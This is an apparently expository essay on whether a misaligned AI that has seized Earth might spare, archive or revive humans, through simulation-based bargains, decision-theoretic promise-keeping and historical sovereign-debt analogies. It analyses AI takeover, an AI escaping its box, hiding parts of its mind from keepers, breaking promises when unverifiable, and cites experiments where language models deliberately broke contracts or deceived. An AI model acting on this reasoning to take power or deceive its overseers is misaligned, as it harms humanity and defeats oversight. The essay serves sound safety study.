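The code change in step 3 is a *binding self-modification*, a change an AI makes to itself so that it will act in a set way regardless of what it learns afterward.

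The offer is meant for an AI that has taken over the real Earth. Nobody is watching that AI, so it will never receive any planets, but it doesn't know this. It knows only that many AIs in its apparent situation are in simulations and are rewarded if they spare people.

This is a form of acausal trade, since the two sides never make contact. The successful civilization gives planets to simulated AIs because it wants people to survive in worlds where humanity failed. The AI in one of those worlds spares people because it expects such civilizations to reward AIs that do. Matolcsi thinks his proposal is equivalent to acausal trade, but he finds simulations easier to reason about. He also points out that the rescue requires the successful civilization to give up planets it could have filled with good lives.

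### When sparing people is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the AI is in one of these simulations. If it is, sparing people gains it 10 planets. If it isn't, sparing people loses it one planet, the Earth. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should spare people if

10p > 1 − p

which means p > 1/11, or about 9%.

The value of p depends on how many civilizations succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose that one civilization in 100 succeeds and runs 10 simulations. There are then 99 real takeovers for every 10 simulated ones, so p is 10/109, or 9.2%, just above the threshold. The successful civilization hands out 100 planets in total, and the 99 real AIs give up 99. In general, the offer works if successful civilizations hand out more planets than the real AIs give up.

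Some commenters under Matolcsi's post therefore thought the number of simulations was a distraction. In the example, a single simulation with a prize of 100 planets would give a planet-maximizing AI the same incentive. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of an AI that reasons this way, but he still preferred many simulations with smaller prizes, because a newly powerful AI might not reason perfectly consistently. It might respond more to *probably* being in a simulation than to a small chance of an enormous prize.

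### How the reason lapses

Simulating one planet well enough to fool a young AI may take fairly little compute. Simulating a galaxy for an AI that has explored it and built far more intelligent successors would take much more. So as the AI expands and still finds no sign of a simulation, it should become more confident that its world is real.

As a made-up example, suppose there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so p starts at 2/3. At each later stage, only some simulators would still be willing to keep the simulation going. The table also includes an AI that has an archive and could run everyone in it as uploads, using a millionth of a planet. Suppose also that simulators would give it 2 planets for doing so, however late it happened.

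| How far the AI has expanded | Simulations still running | p | Worth sparing the Earth for 10 planets? | Worth running the uploads for 2 planets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | All | 67% | Yes | Yes |
| Solar system | 1 in 10 | 17% | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby stars | 1 in 100 | 2% | No | Yes |
| One galaxy | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | No | Yes |
| Many galaxies | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million | No | No |

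Matolcsi expects p to fall in this way, so he wants the AI to change its code at the start. Once it has conquered enough of the universe to be sure that nobody is testing it, it no longer has its original reason to spare people, but the change still prevents it from deciding to harm them.

### What archived people would get

Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward of 10 planets in proportion to the number of people it killed during its takeover. He would still give it 2 planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free. He would also give it 2 if it found it necessary to kill everyone physically but uploaded their brains and ran them in a virtual environment, as long as the uploads had experiences like those of people with bodies.

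The AI earns a reward only if it both saves the uploads and runs them, so it would earn nothing by storing everyone and never running them.

If running the uploads takes c planets' worth of resources, doing so is worthwhile when

2p > c(1 − p)

For small c, this means p must exceed about c/2. In the table, c is a millionth, so the AI has a reason to run the uploads until p falls below about 1 in 2 million. But c could be much smaller. If uploads needed no more material than the 100-billion-ton space station Turchin imagined for living people, c would be less than a fifty-billionth of the Earth, and the AI would have a reason to run them until p fell to about 1 in 120 billion.

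It's hard to know whether an AI would ever become that confident. Matolcsi notes that even a widely travelled AI should doubt its own perceptions and its estimates of how much computing power might exist outside a simulation. This is the strongest argument that the AI would run archived people, because running them takes so few resources that a small doubt could be enough. But if p falls far enough, the reason to run them disappears, and when p is one in a billion, many other unlikely possibilities deserve about as much attention.

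The archive also avoids a possible delay. An AI that spared people by leaving the Earth habitable might have to build its first factories somewhere else, such as Mars, and begin its expansion later. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. An AI that cared about every galaxy wouldn't accept that loss in exchange for 10 planets. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could offer it more, since even with competing aliens a year's delay would probably lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach.

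One commenter thought that an AI in this position might quickly scan people's brains and revive humanity a few years later, and that it was much less likely to spare the people now alive. Another agreed that scanning would let the AI give up much less, but added that people obviously don't want to be scanned. If both are right, this kind of reward is more likely to lead to an archive than to a spared Earth, and the archived people would depend on the AI to run them later.

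### Whether anyone could afford to pay

Soares's main doubt is that there may be too few successful civilizations to rescue all the failed ones. He discusses this using the *many-worlds* interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. The people most eager to rescue us would be in branches that split from ours only recently and where humanity went on to succeed. But Soares guesses that the outcome is already close to settled, so almost every recent branch will end the same way. If success depended on 75 even-odds quantum events all going right, only about one branch in 38 billion trillion would succeed.

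By the earlier rule, if one planet is at stake in each failed world, each successful civilization has to give up more planets than there are failures for every success. If one civilization in a billion succeeds, that is about a billion planets, or around a hundredth of a galaxy with 100 billion of them. With 75 quantum events, it is about 4 × 10²² planets. Ord's figures imply that about 15 billion galaxies are within reach, which would hold only about 1.5 × 10²¹ planets at 100 billion each, so the successful civilization would not have enough. If it provided only for uploads, at a millionth of a planet each, it would have enough even in this case.

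Matolcsi objected to starting from the present. A civilization that split off 200 years ago could also compensate the AI, as long as it was similar enough to ours that its people had the same fears and thought of the same plan. He also found the figure hard to reconcile with Soares's own work on AI safety. If chance events in the coming years can barely change the outcome, one person's career can barely change it either, and that person might save more lives by buying mosquito nets.

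Soares answered that people can be uncertain about something that is already physically settled, and that they should act on that uncertainty. He agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough if the events could begin 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. But he thought such distant relatives would have a huge number of failed worlds to care about, and might not choose ours.

Soares also argued that simulators would have to guess what kinds of AI really arise, and that their guesses would be so inaccurate that real AIs could ignore the simulations. Matolcsi proposed a bet. While they were working out the terms, Matolcsi persuaded him that simulators could avoid guessing by watching for nearby alien species about to launch an AI of their own, and Soares withdrew the argument.

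Soares still thought this made the simulation unnecessary. The watchers could approach the alien AI and buy its makers from it, as in the sale to aliens. This would change the terms for archived people, because a buyer might pay for people in storage, but a simulator following Matolcsi's terms pays only if the AI runs them itself.

### Whether the offer is a threat

Nelson's version relies on punishment, because Alice's AI shuts off the copy if it misbehaves. Many theorists think a sensible agent should ignore such threats, since nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that never gives in. Soares thought Matolcsi's plan would count as a threat to any AI that cared about the quality of its own experiences across all its copies, and that such an AI would ignore it. Before learning anything about the outside world, an AI could even make itself unable to respond to threats.

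Matolcsi says he is offering a trade. A paperclip-maximizing AI gets more paperclips in total than it would without the simulations. An AI that refuses still gets a pleasant retirement on a server. He wants every simulated AI to end up glad it was created, partly so that the offer won't count as a threat.

That answer works well for AIs that want planets, but less well for an AI that wants only to survive. For AIs of the second kind, Matolcsi suggests guaranteeing survival to one that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, giving a 50% chance to one that only spares people, and giving at most 25% to one that harms them unnecessarily. He can say that any chance is better than never having existed, but an AI that already exists may see a 25% chance of survival as a 75% chance of being shut down for disobedience. Several commenters also warned that an AI vulnerable to this kind of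 pressure would be vulnerable to it from everyone else, and might soon lose everything it had.

### What the simulators might want

The AI also has to guess who is simulating it. Soares saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to "the monkeys". Matolcsi thinks a simulation of Earth just before an AI takeover would most likely interest the descendants of people on Earth, some of whom would remember fearing a takeover. He published the proposal partly to give future AIs evidence that humans really want to make this offer.

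One commenter asked whether the same reasoning means we should be kinder to crows, in case a civilization descended from crows is simulating us. Matolcsi thought this was only a slight reason to be kinder, because no crow had ever hoped to win a war against primates and then reward primates who treated crows well.

A more serious worry is that a misaligned AI, after winning, could also run simulations and reward the young AIs in them for ignoring people. Matolcsi answers that the rewards would take most of the resources. Many humans would give up several planets to save the Earth, but an AI that values planets equally would not give up several to gain one. This answer depends on humans being unusual in caring so much about a single planet.

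People would also have to follow through. Matolcsi admits that once he and his friends were safe and a million years had passed, he might no longer want to spend 10 good planets on this, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. A commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep such a promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money.

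Matolcsi later softened the commitment. He would honor it if no serious new objection came up and the only drawback was leaving a small part of the universe unused. Humans would then face the same problem as a secure AI with an archive, because the danger that made them want to help would be over. If young AIs expect this, the offer would persuade them less, even before any human has broken a promise. It would help that people could contribute from their own shares, so he would not have to persuade everyone.

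### Whether the AI would bind itself or look first

An AI would prefer to find out whether it was in a simulation and spare people only if it was. Matolcsi's simulators try to prevent this by giving no reward to an AI that investigates before changing its code. He says investigating includes building much smarter successors, starting large-scale space colonization, and running computations designed to strain the simulators.

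Suppose the simulators have a chance d of catching an AI that looks first. If they don't catch it, it collects the 10 planets in a simulation and loses nothing in reality, so looking is worth 10p(1 − d) on average. Binding itself at once is worth 10p − (1 − p). Binding is better if

10pd > 1 − p

A 5% chance of being caught is enough to deter the AI from looking if p is 2/3, but the chance has to be above 40% if p is 1/5. A far smaller chance would deter an AI that only has to run uploads, because it loses so little by binding itself.

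So an AI that still thought it was quite likely to be in a simulation would often do better to bind itself, though it might not be able to do so reliably. Matolcsi notes that it would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself, so that neither it nor its successors could drift away from the commitment. He expects it to need a solution anyway before building successors, and the rules let it take as long as it needs. But an AI clever enough to do this might also be able to tell whether its world was simulated or real without running any special test. One commenter suspected that these arguments would not trouble AIs at all, and that people were projecting their own confusion onto them.

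Some AIs might not need to change their code. An agent that uses *updateless decision theory* follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned which situation it was in, so it would keep a good bargain even after discovering that it was in the real world. A commenter asked why an earlier self should overrule a later one that knows more. The usual answer uses the example of a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him in town. Once there, she would gain by not paying, but if she is the kind of person who wouldn't pay, he leaves her in the desert.

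### Whether storing now and reviving later would be enough

An archive lets an AI store everyone, spread across the galaxy, and decide later whether its world is real. If it finds that it is in a simulation, it can still run the uploads and ask for its 2 planets, and if its world is real, it can leave the uploads in storage. It gives up almost nothing by waiting, because it still has everyone's records.

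Simulators have to refuse an AI that stores people, investigates and only then offers to run them, because accepting would defeat their own purpose. They run simulations because they want people to live in the worlds where humanity failed, and in those worlds such an AI would never revive anyone. Under a strict reading of Matolcsi's rules, the AI loses its chance of payment when it begins large-scale colonization without having bound itself, however high p still is. The table above generously assumes that simulators would pay an AI that commits late.

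Nelson was more hopeful about late changes of mind. His list of ways his plan could fail included an AI that destroys the world before it considers simulations. He later added that this might still be a partial success if the AI reconsidered and recreated a world for people to live in. An archive would make that much easier, because the AI would have the original people to put in that world. But the AI would be reconsidering late, when it had the least reason to think anyone was watching.

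An AI that stored people at the start could satisfy the simulators if it also bound itself to revive them. Matolcsi's simulators examine how well the AI has secured its own future behaviour and that of its successors, so they wouldn't have to wait a billion years to see whether it kept its word. They could examine a commitment to start running everyone within 10 years in the same way. They should require a date, because an AI that promised only to revive people "eventually" could delay forever without breaking its promise. They should also require the AI to revive everyone, because otherwise it could meet its obligation by briefly running a few people.

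## A promise of revival given before the AI takes power

Before the AI is secure, people have bargaining power. They run the power stations it depends on, they can resist it, and they may decide whether it ever leaves the computers on which its makers test it. So the AI might promise to revive people once it is secure if they help it now or let it store them without a fight.

An AI's promise to revive people, made before it takes power, has a commitment problem. People would do their part first, and once the AI was secure, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise.

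### The desert and the toxin

The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the example now known as *Parfit's hitchhiker* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A stranded traveller promises a driver a large reward once they reach his home, but he can't lie convincingly and never does anything that would be worse for himself. He knows he wouldn't pay once he was home. The driver can see this in his face and leaves him in the desert.

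The bargain over revival resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take a stranded traveller home only if he believes the traveller's promise to pay him afterwards. The AI is like the traveller, people are like the driver, and the AI's secure position is like the traveller's home. But Parfit's driver can tell from the traveller's face whether the promise is sincere, and people may not have any such way to judge an AI's promise.

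Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) bears on whether the traveller could get around the problem by sincerely intending to pay. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and you receive the money before the afternoon whether or not you later drink. You know tonight that by then you will have no reason to drink. Kavka thought you therefore couldn't form the intention, because people base their intentions on their reasons for acting, and a reward for intending to drink is not a reason to drink.

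If he is right, an AI that expects to have no reason to revive anyone can't sincerely intend to do so just because sincerity would win people over, and a scan of its intentions would expose a false promise. But an AI that hadn't thought this through might sincerely intend to revive people, pass the scan, and drop the intention later. That would satisfy the billionaire, who pays for the intention alone, but not people who want the revival to happen.

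### What the decision theories recommend

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges each act by what it would cause. Once the traveller is home, paying only loses him money, so he shouldn't pay. A secure AI that follows this theory breaks its promise for the same reason.

David Gauthier defended a different rule, *constrained maximisation*, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement that leaves it better off than no agreement would, if it expects the other side to do the same. Gauthier argued that this disposition is worth having because others can often, though not always, tell who has it. A traveller who follows this rule pays, because getting home and paying is much better than dying in the desert. By the same reasoning, a constrained maximiser should drink the toxin, because a day's illness and $1 million are better than neither.

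Yudkowsky and Soares also think the traveller should pay. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they treat a decision as the output of a procedure, and other agents may be able to work out that output in advance. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the traveller's procedure determines both what he does and what the driver predicts. If it outputs "pay", he loses the fare but gets a lift out of the desert, whereas if it outputs "don't pay", he keeps the fare but probably dies.

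The 2020 paper values the risk of dying at $1 million. If the fare is $1,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time, a traveller who would pay gains an average of 0.99 × $999,000, or about $989,000. One who wouldn't pay gains an average of 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000.

The same calculation works for revival. Let G be what the AI gains from people's help and R the burden of reviving them. People help an AI that will keep its promise with probability h, and an AI that will cheat with probability c. Keeping the promise is the better policy if h(G − R) > cG, or in other words if

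(h − c)/h > R/G

If people would help a cheat just as readily as an honest AI, the left side is zero and the AI does better by cheating. But if revival takes only a trillionth of what the AI gains, people need only a very slight ability to tell the two apart for honesty to be the better choice.

| Theory | Does the secure AI revive people? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | No | Unless it bound itself earlier and the binding still holds |
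| Constrained maximisation | Yes | The whole deal left it better off than no deal |
| Functional decision theory | Yes | People's help depended on whether it would keep its promise |

Gauthier's rule seems more generous toward naive people than functional decision theory is. A constrained maximiser would apparently pay even a driver who rescued everybody, because the ride still left the maximiser better off. An agent that follows functional decision theory wouldn't pay that driver.

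Yudkowsky and Soares compare the traveller's choice with another well-known problem. A predictor sets out two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. You can see that the million is there. Most philosophers say you should take both boxes, but under functional decision theory you should leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider leaving it exactly equivalent to paying the driver. They suspect that philosophers who would pay him but take both boxes are reacting to the vivid image of dying in a desert, or to the feeling that one ought to pay a debt.

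The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed an article by Yudkowsky and Soares on the theory for a journal, takes both boxes. He explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using examples such as a man who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory, the man should refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the man is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A secure AI could make the same argument for breaking its promise, because it already has people's help and can't lose it by cheating.

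Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theory makes agents better off. Among agents who can see a full box, those who take both boxes end up richer. Agents who follow functional decision theory do better only if we also count how often they find the box full. The theory also requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical procedure gave a different output from the one it gives, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to calculate what would follow. A secure AI would have to make this calculation to decide whether people would have refused to help a cheat.

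Schwarz would rather build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. Similarly, an AI that cared about keeping its word would revive people under any of these theories, because doing so would get it something it wanted.

An AI that follows causal decision theory can also commit itself in advance. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if the other is also written to cooperate. This requires no unusual decision theory, because each program's readable code causes the other's response. The AI might therefore change its own code before asking people for help, so that it would have to revive them later. But it gains from doing this only if people can see the change and would refuse to help without it. Functional decision theory leads to the same requirement.

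### Soares's boxed AI

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares considers whether people could meet that requirement. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is locked in a box to which you have the key. The AI gets nothing if it stays inside, so it offers you half the universe for its release. Soares expects a real AI would hack or manipulate you instead, but he sets this aside to see whether the bargain could work.

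Suppose an AI promises you half the universe if you release it. You inspect it, don't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. That gives you a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than what the next AI might leave you, so you release it. But you would have released any AI that looked like this one, including those that would break the promise. Much later, the AI realizes that you were guessing. Keeping its promise would not have made you any more likely to release it, so it takes everything and ends up with twice as many paperclips.

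This holds even for an AI that follows functional decision theory, which some people expect to be generally cooperative. Soares answers them with a variation on the two boxes in which the person filling them doesn't consider what the AI will do. An AI that would leave $1,000 behind if a predictor had filled the boxes takes both here, since leaving the money gains it nothing.

The promise binds the AI only if you can tell how it will behave far in the future, when it may be much more intelligent. An honest AI has a strong incentive to make its mind readable so that its keepers will release it. A dishonest one has an even stronger incentive to seem readable, since it would be released without having to keep its promise. Soares imagines an AI that leaves a few obscure parts in its mind. Its keepers understand most of what they see and let it out. A superintelligent alien reading the same mind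 would find a password hidden in those parts, and the AI would cooperate with the alien but cheat the keepers.

You would also have to check what the AI was promising. Soares worries that the AI might build "a bunch of vaguely human-shaped piles of paperclips" on your half of the universe. Similarly, an AI that promised revival might run each person for a second, or run them all without most of their memories, and count the promise as kept.

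Other AIs might also compete with people for the deal. Soares thinks that if a second AI were nearly ready and could read the first one, it could offer its cooperation for less than half the universe.

### Would people who could check the promise need it?

Soares writes that "those who can deal with devils, don't need to," because they could build a good AI instead. He argues that it's harder to verify that an AI will help you because of a bargain than that it will simply help you. He also describes how people who could check an AI could use that ability to build a good one. They would keep the paperclip AI suspended on a disk unless it wrote the code for a new AI, and they would run the new AI only if they could see that it would use 99.9% of the universe for humanity's benefit and the rest for paperclips. If the paperclip AI refused, they could store it and try a different one.

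This argument is convincing when people have the AI under control and plenty of time, but less so when the AI has already escaped and still needs their power stations. They can't suspend it then, and they may have no time to build another. If they had learned to read its code by that point, a bargain might be their best option. Soares could reply that people with that ability would probably have used it before the AI escaped.

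People might also try to check something much simpler than an entire mind, but they would still have to check that the AI would leave it alone. Suppose the AI put the archive in a sealed machine with its own power supply and a program to revive everyone after a hundred years. Engineers might be able to verify that machine without knowing how to build a safe AI, but an AI whose position was secure could take the machine apart. Soares makes the same point about commitments in an AI's code, which are useless if another part of its mind can later overwrite them.

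DiGiovanni notes that in bargaining between AIs, some commitments are especially hard to verify because they concern how an AI would have acted if it had believed something else. People would face a similar problem with a promise of revival. They would be checking the AI while it still needed them, but they would want to know what it would do once it knew it didn't.

More hopefully, people may need only a slight ability to spot cheats. By the earlier formula, this is enough when revival takes few resources, though it is not enough to build a safe AI.

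But the AI could plan to keep its promise only where people can test whether it will. Suppose they have a working test in one case out of a hundred and are guessing in the other 99. The people with a working test would see that the AI was going to keep its promise and would help it. The people who were guessing would help it as often as before. So the AI would get as much help as one that always kept its promises, while keeping its own in only one case out of a hundred.

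To keep its promise only if people could really tell whether it would, the AI has to find out later whether they could. Soares thinks it could find out, because people who fail to look in the right place leave evidence of their failure, and he mentions brain scans as one source. An AI with an archive would have scans of the people it had bargained with. It might be able to learn from them what each person knew when she agreed to help, which would make it easier to find an excuse not to revive her.

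The less an AI promised, the surer it needs to be that people couldn't tell whether it would keep its word. Soares puts a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in reach, so an AI that had promised one should keep its word unless the chance that people could really tell was below that. This is roughly the chance of getting 80 heads in a row, and he thinks a superintelligence could be that confident. Revival could take far less than a star system. If it took only the 100 billion tons of Turchin's space station, that would be around 10⁻⁴⁰ of the total, or roughly the chance of getting over 130 heads in a row. Soares agrees that small things are easier to get than large ones. He guesses that an AI wouldn't give people a few kilograms of computing material, but allows that he might be wrong. His argument is weakest for requests like revival as uploads. Still, it's hard to say what an AI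 would do about a probability that small.

### Do language models keep their side when nobody can respond?

Researchers have begun to test whether current AI models keep agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had three language models carry out 11-week catering contracts. The customer's payments were due in odd-numbered weeks and the supplier's deliveries in even-numbered ones, so the last payment was due after the last delivery, when the supplier could no longer respond. In one set of games, the other party was a program that kept to the contract unless the model broke it first. The table gives the share of 180 games in which each model broke the contract.

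| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the goods. It complied in about 83% of the turns before any breach by the supplier, as you would expect from a customer who makes five payments out of six. Someone who had watched only the first five would have thought it completely reliable. This makes it hard to judge an AI by its record, because an AI that still needs people has been tested only while it had something to gain by complying.

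Most of the customers' breaches seem to have been deliberate. Another model reviewed the customers' reasoning and classified an average of 94% of the breaches as deliberate, though 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning.

The experiment is limited because the prompts told the models to maximise their own utility, the contracts were written for the test, and the partners were scripted programs. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break contracts first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of such breaches fell to between 3% and 13%. The results therefore show how these models pursue a goal when nobody has told them to be honest, rather than a fixed trait. A misaligned AI might also pursue its goals without any such instruction, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

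*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI models plan to break their promises. Three models played six games over 10 rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model broke its word, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. Where deception was most common, this was true in over 90% of cases. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to read an AI's intentions, as long as the AI writes them down. But the same model could keep its word throughout one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so honesty in one test is weak evidence of honesty in the next.

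In an earlier, less encouraging experiment by the same team, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine older models played games with a single round, so nobody could respond to a broken promise. The models broke their promises in 57% of scenarios, and in most of these cases their reasoning showed little or no awareness of this. A monitor that checked only for talk of deception would have missed those cases. However, the researchers had assigned the promises and asked for only brief reasoning. The models also broke promises less often when they could profit at the group's expense (38% of cases) than when they could profit without harming the group (73%).

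### People who agreed and people taken by force

An AI that stores people by force makes no bargain with them. It gets their brains whether or not they believe it will revive them. Even an AI that always kept useful bargains would have no promise to keep to them.

An earlier bargain might be possible, because people decide whether to build powerful AI and whether to release it. If they could foresee that a particular AI would revive everyone it stored, they might resist it less, and an AI that follows functional decision theory might then have a reason to revive even those it had taken by force. Soares thinks this is unlikely, because he expects that humanity will be unable to stop itself from releasing a dangerous AI. If people would have released the AI regardless of how it was going to treat them, its release gives it no reason to revive them.

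Even if people consent to being stored, the AI may have no reason to revive them. The more desperate they are, the less honest it needs to be to get their consent. Suppose an AI surrounds a city and tells the residents that they can either be stored, with a promise of revival, or die. They lose nothing by accepting, so they would accept whether the chance of revival was 90% or one in a million. Since they would have agreed anyway, the AI has no reason to keep the promise.

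The promise has more force when people can refuse to cooperate. For example, 10,000 engineers might run the power stations an AI needs, be able to delay it for years by shutting the stations down, and have a reliable way to check its future behaviour. They will keep working only if the check shows that it will revive them. The AI then gains by being honest, and under both Gauthier's rule and functional decision theory it should keep its word after it is secure.

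The engineers could also ask the AI to revive everyone else. Reviving 8 billion people as uploads would take 800,000 times the resources needed to revive 10,000, but that would still be a tiny share of what a secure AI controls. If the engineers made reviving everyone a condition, the AI would have a reason to revive people it had taken by force, who had never been asked to agree to anything. If they forgot to mention everyone else, the AI could revive only the engineers and still keep its promise.

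## How rulers who could not be sued came to repay their debts

For centuries, people who lent money to the English Crown had no legal way to make it repay them. Getzler (2025) recounts in *Monstrans de droit, Petition of Right, and Liability for Crown Debt* that the jurist Bracton wrote around 1230 that a subject wronged by the king could only petition him to put it right. If the king refused, his punishment was to "await God the Avenger". Later kings usually let the courts hear claims that would have succeeded against a private person, but the king could still refuse for reasons of policy. The petition system lasted until the 1860s.

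A secure AI that had promised to revive people would be much like a ruler who could not be sued, since no higher authority could hear a complaint against it. Yet by the 1730s the British government owed about £50 million and could borrow at 3%, so lenders evidently had some reason to trust it.

### The Stop of the Exchequer

Charles II borrowed heavily from London's goldsmith-bankers and promised them taxes he had not yet collected. In the autumn of 1671 the bankers refused to lend any more, according to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*. On 2 January 1672 the Crown announced that it would use the promised taxes for other purposes. This default became known as the *Stop of the Exchequer*, after the office that received royal revenue. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, put the debt at over £1 million, at a time when taxes brought in about £1.5 million a year.

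The Crown kept paying some of its other creditors. Treasury records on British History Online list repayments over the next six months to private lenders such as Peter Blackwell, who received about £60. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, adds that the Crown did not repudiate debts that Parliament had authorised. A secure AI could likewise keep its agreements with powerful allies and still break its promise to archived people.

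The bankers received long-term debt in place of their old claims, but the Crown still owed them much of the interest in 1688. They sued, in what became known as the Bankers' Case (1690–1700). Parliament then took over settling claims against the Crown, according to Figley and Tidmarsh's *The Appropriations Power and Sovereign Immunity* (2009). Milevsky's *Diary of a Default* (2017) dates the bankers' debt becoming part of the national debt to 34 years after the Stop. Under the terms given in a Tax Research UK blog post, *Money from 1672 to 1694 the years of change* (2021), the government halved the principal and paid 3% a year on the rest, so someone who had lent £100 would have received £1.50 a year from 1706.

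These bankers are the Crown creditors who most resemble archived people, because they had already handed over their money and by 1706 the government could borrow from others.

### What changed after 1688

Earlier Stuart kings had treated lenders even worse. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628.

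In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and took much more control of royal finances. North and Weingast argue that this made royal promises credible because other people could now stop the Crown from breaking them. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented the owners of wealth, or dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament set aside a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 lenders formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loans. If the government stopped paying interest, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, so a default would cut off money the government still expected to use.

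The king gained from this too. Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, which left him with less reason to cheat his lenders.

North and Weingast give these figures for the government's debt and the interest on its new long-term loans:

| Period | Debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | only short-term loans, at 6–30% |
| Mid-1690s | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
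| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| About 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| About 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 despite the new rules, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection.

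This weakens the evidence from interest rates, but it doesn't explain the amounts lent. Cox replies that lenders who distrust a ruler mostly lend him less, or for shorter periods, because a higher rate gives him more reason to default. By that measure, the change was sudden. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and by 1715 it had £29.6 million.

In *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*, Li (2019) examined the debt left over from the Stop. Its holders had gone years without interest, but once Parliament authorised payment, the yield fell below its level when Charles II was paying. Buyers apparently trusted Parliament more than they had trusted the king. So the new rules probably made a difference, although conditions across Europe must also have contributed to the slow fall in rates after 1700.

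North and Weingast think the threat to depose the king helped to keep him honest. Cox thinks this threat did little, and that Parliament's main weapon was to grant taxes for short periods and let them expire if the king misbehaved. He estimates that the taxes it could cut off this way made up about 7% of James II's yearly income and 69% of William and Mary's. On either account, the Crown became more reliable once it depended on people who could refuse it something.

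### Bargaining while power shifts

Parliament bargained with a king who would keep needing money, but people bargaining with a rising AI would be losing power to it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why such bargains fail. Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise to go easy on its rival later. The rival may therefore attack while it still has a chance, even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

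Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people and an AI both want resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. People would have a 60% chance of winning today but only a 5% chance next year. A fight today is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to people and 40 − 10 = 30 to the AI, so both would do better by agreeing to split the resources 60 to 40. But suppose the AI can hand over people's share only next year. By then a fight would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to people, so they would have no reason to resist if the AI gave them nothing. If people foresee this, they will fight today, while fighting is still worth 50 to them.

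A promise of revival has the same commitment problem.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a more general argument in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Acemoglu argues that this doesn't hold in politics, because no one can enforce a contract against those who control the state. If a group gave up power to whoever would use it best in return for compensation, the new rulers could stop paying. Similarly, rulers who keep power can't sell a binding promise to use it well.

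So people could be right to refuse a peaceful takeover even if the AI would gain enough from it to compensate everyone many times over. To accept safely, they would need to receive the compensation before handing over power, or keep some power afterwards. People who go into storage in return for later revival give up their power before they are compensated and keep none afterwards.

### When a good reputation is not enough

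A ruler might still repay his debts so that he can borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff modeled a country whose only penalty for default is that nobody will lend to it again. The country can still invest its own money abroad, and the people it invests with keep their side of the deal. They showed that under these conditions reputation alone cannot support any lending.

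A country with alternating good and bad years might earn 110 in the good ones and 90 in the bad ones. It borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 10.5 in the next good year. If it defaults one good year and invests the 10.5 abroad at the same 5% interest, it has about 11.03 to spend in the next bad year, instead of a loan of 10. It can then invest 10.5 again in every later good year, so it is better off in every bad year and no worse off in any good one. Lenders who expect this default won't lend to the country at all.

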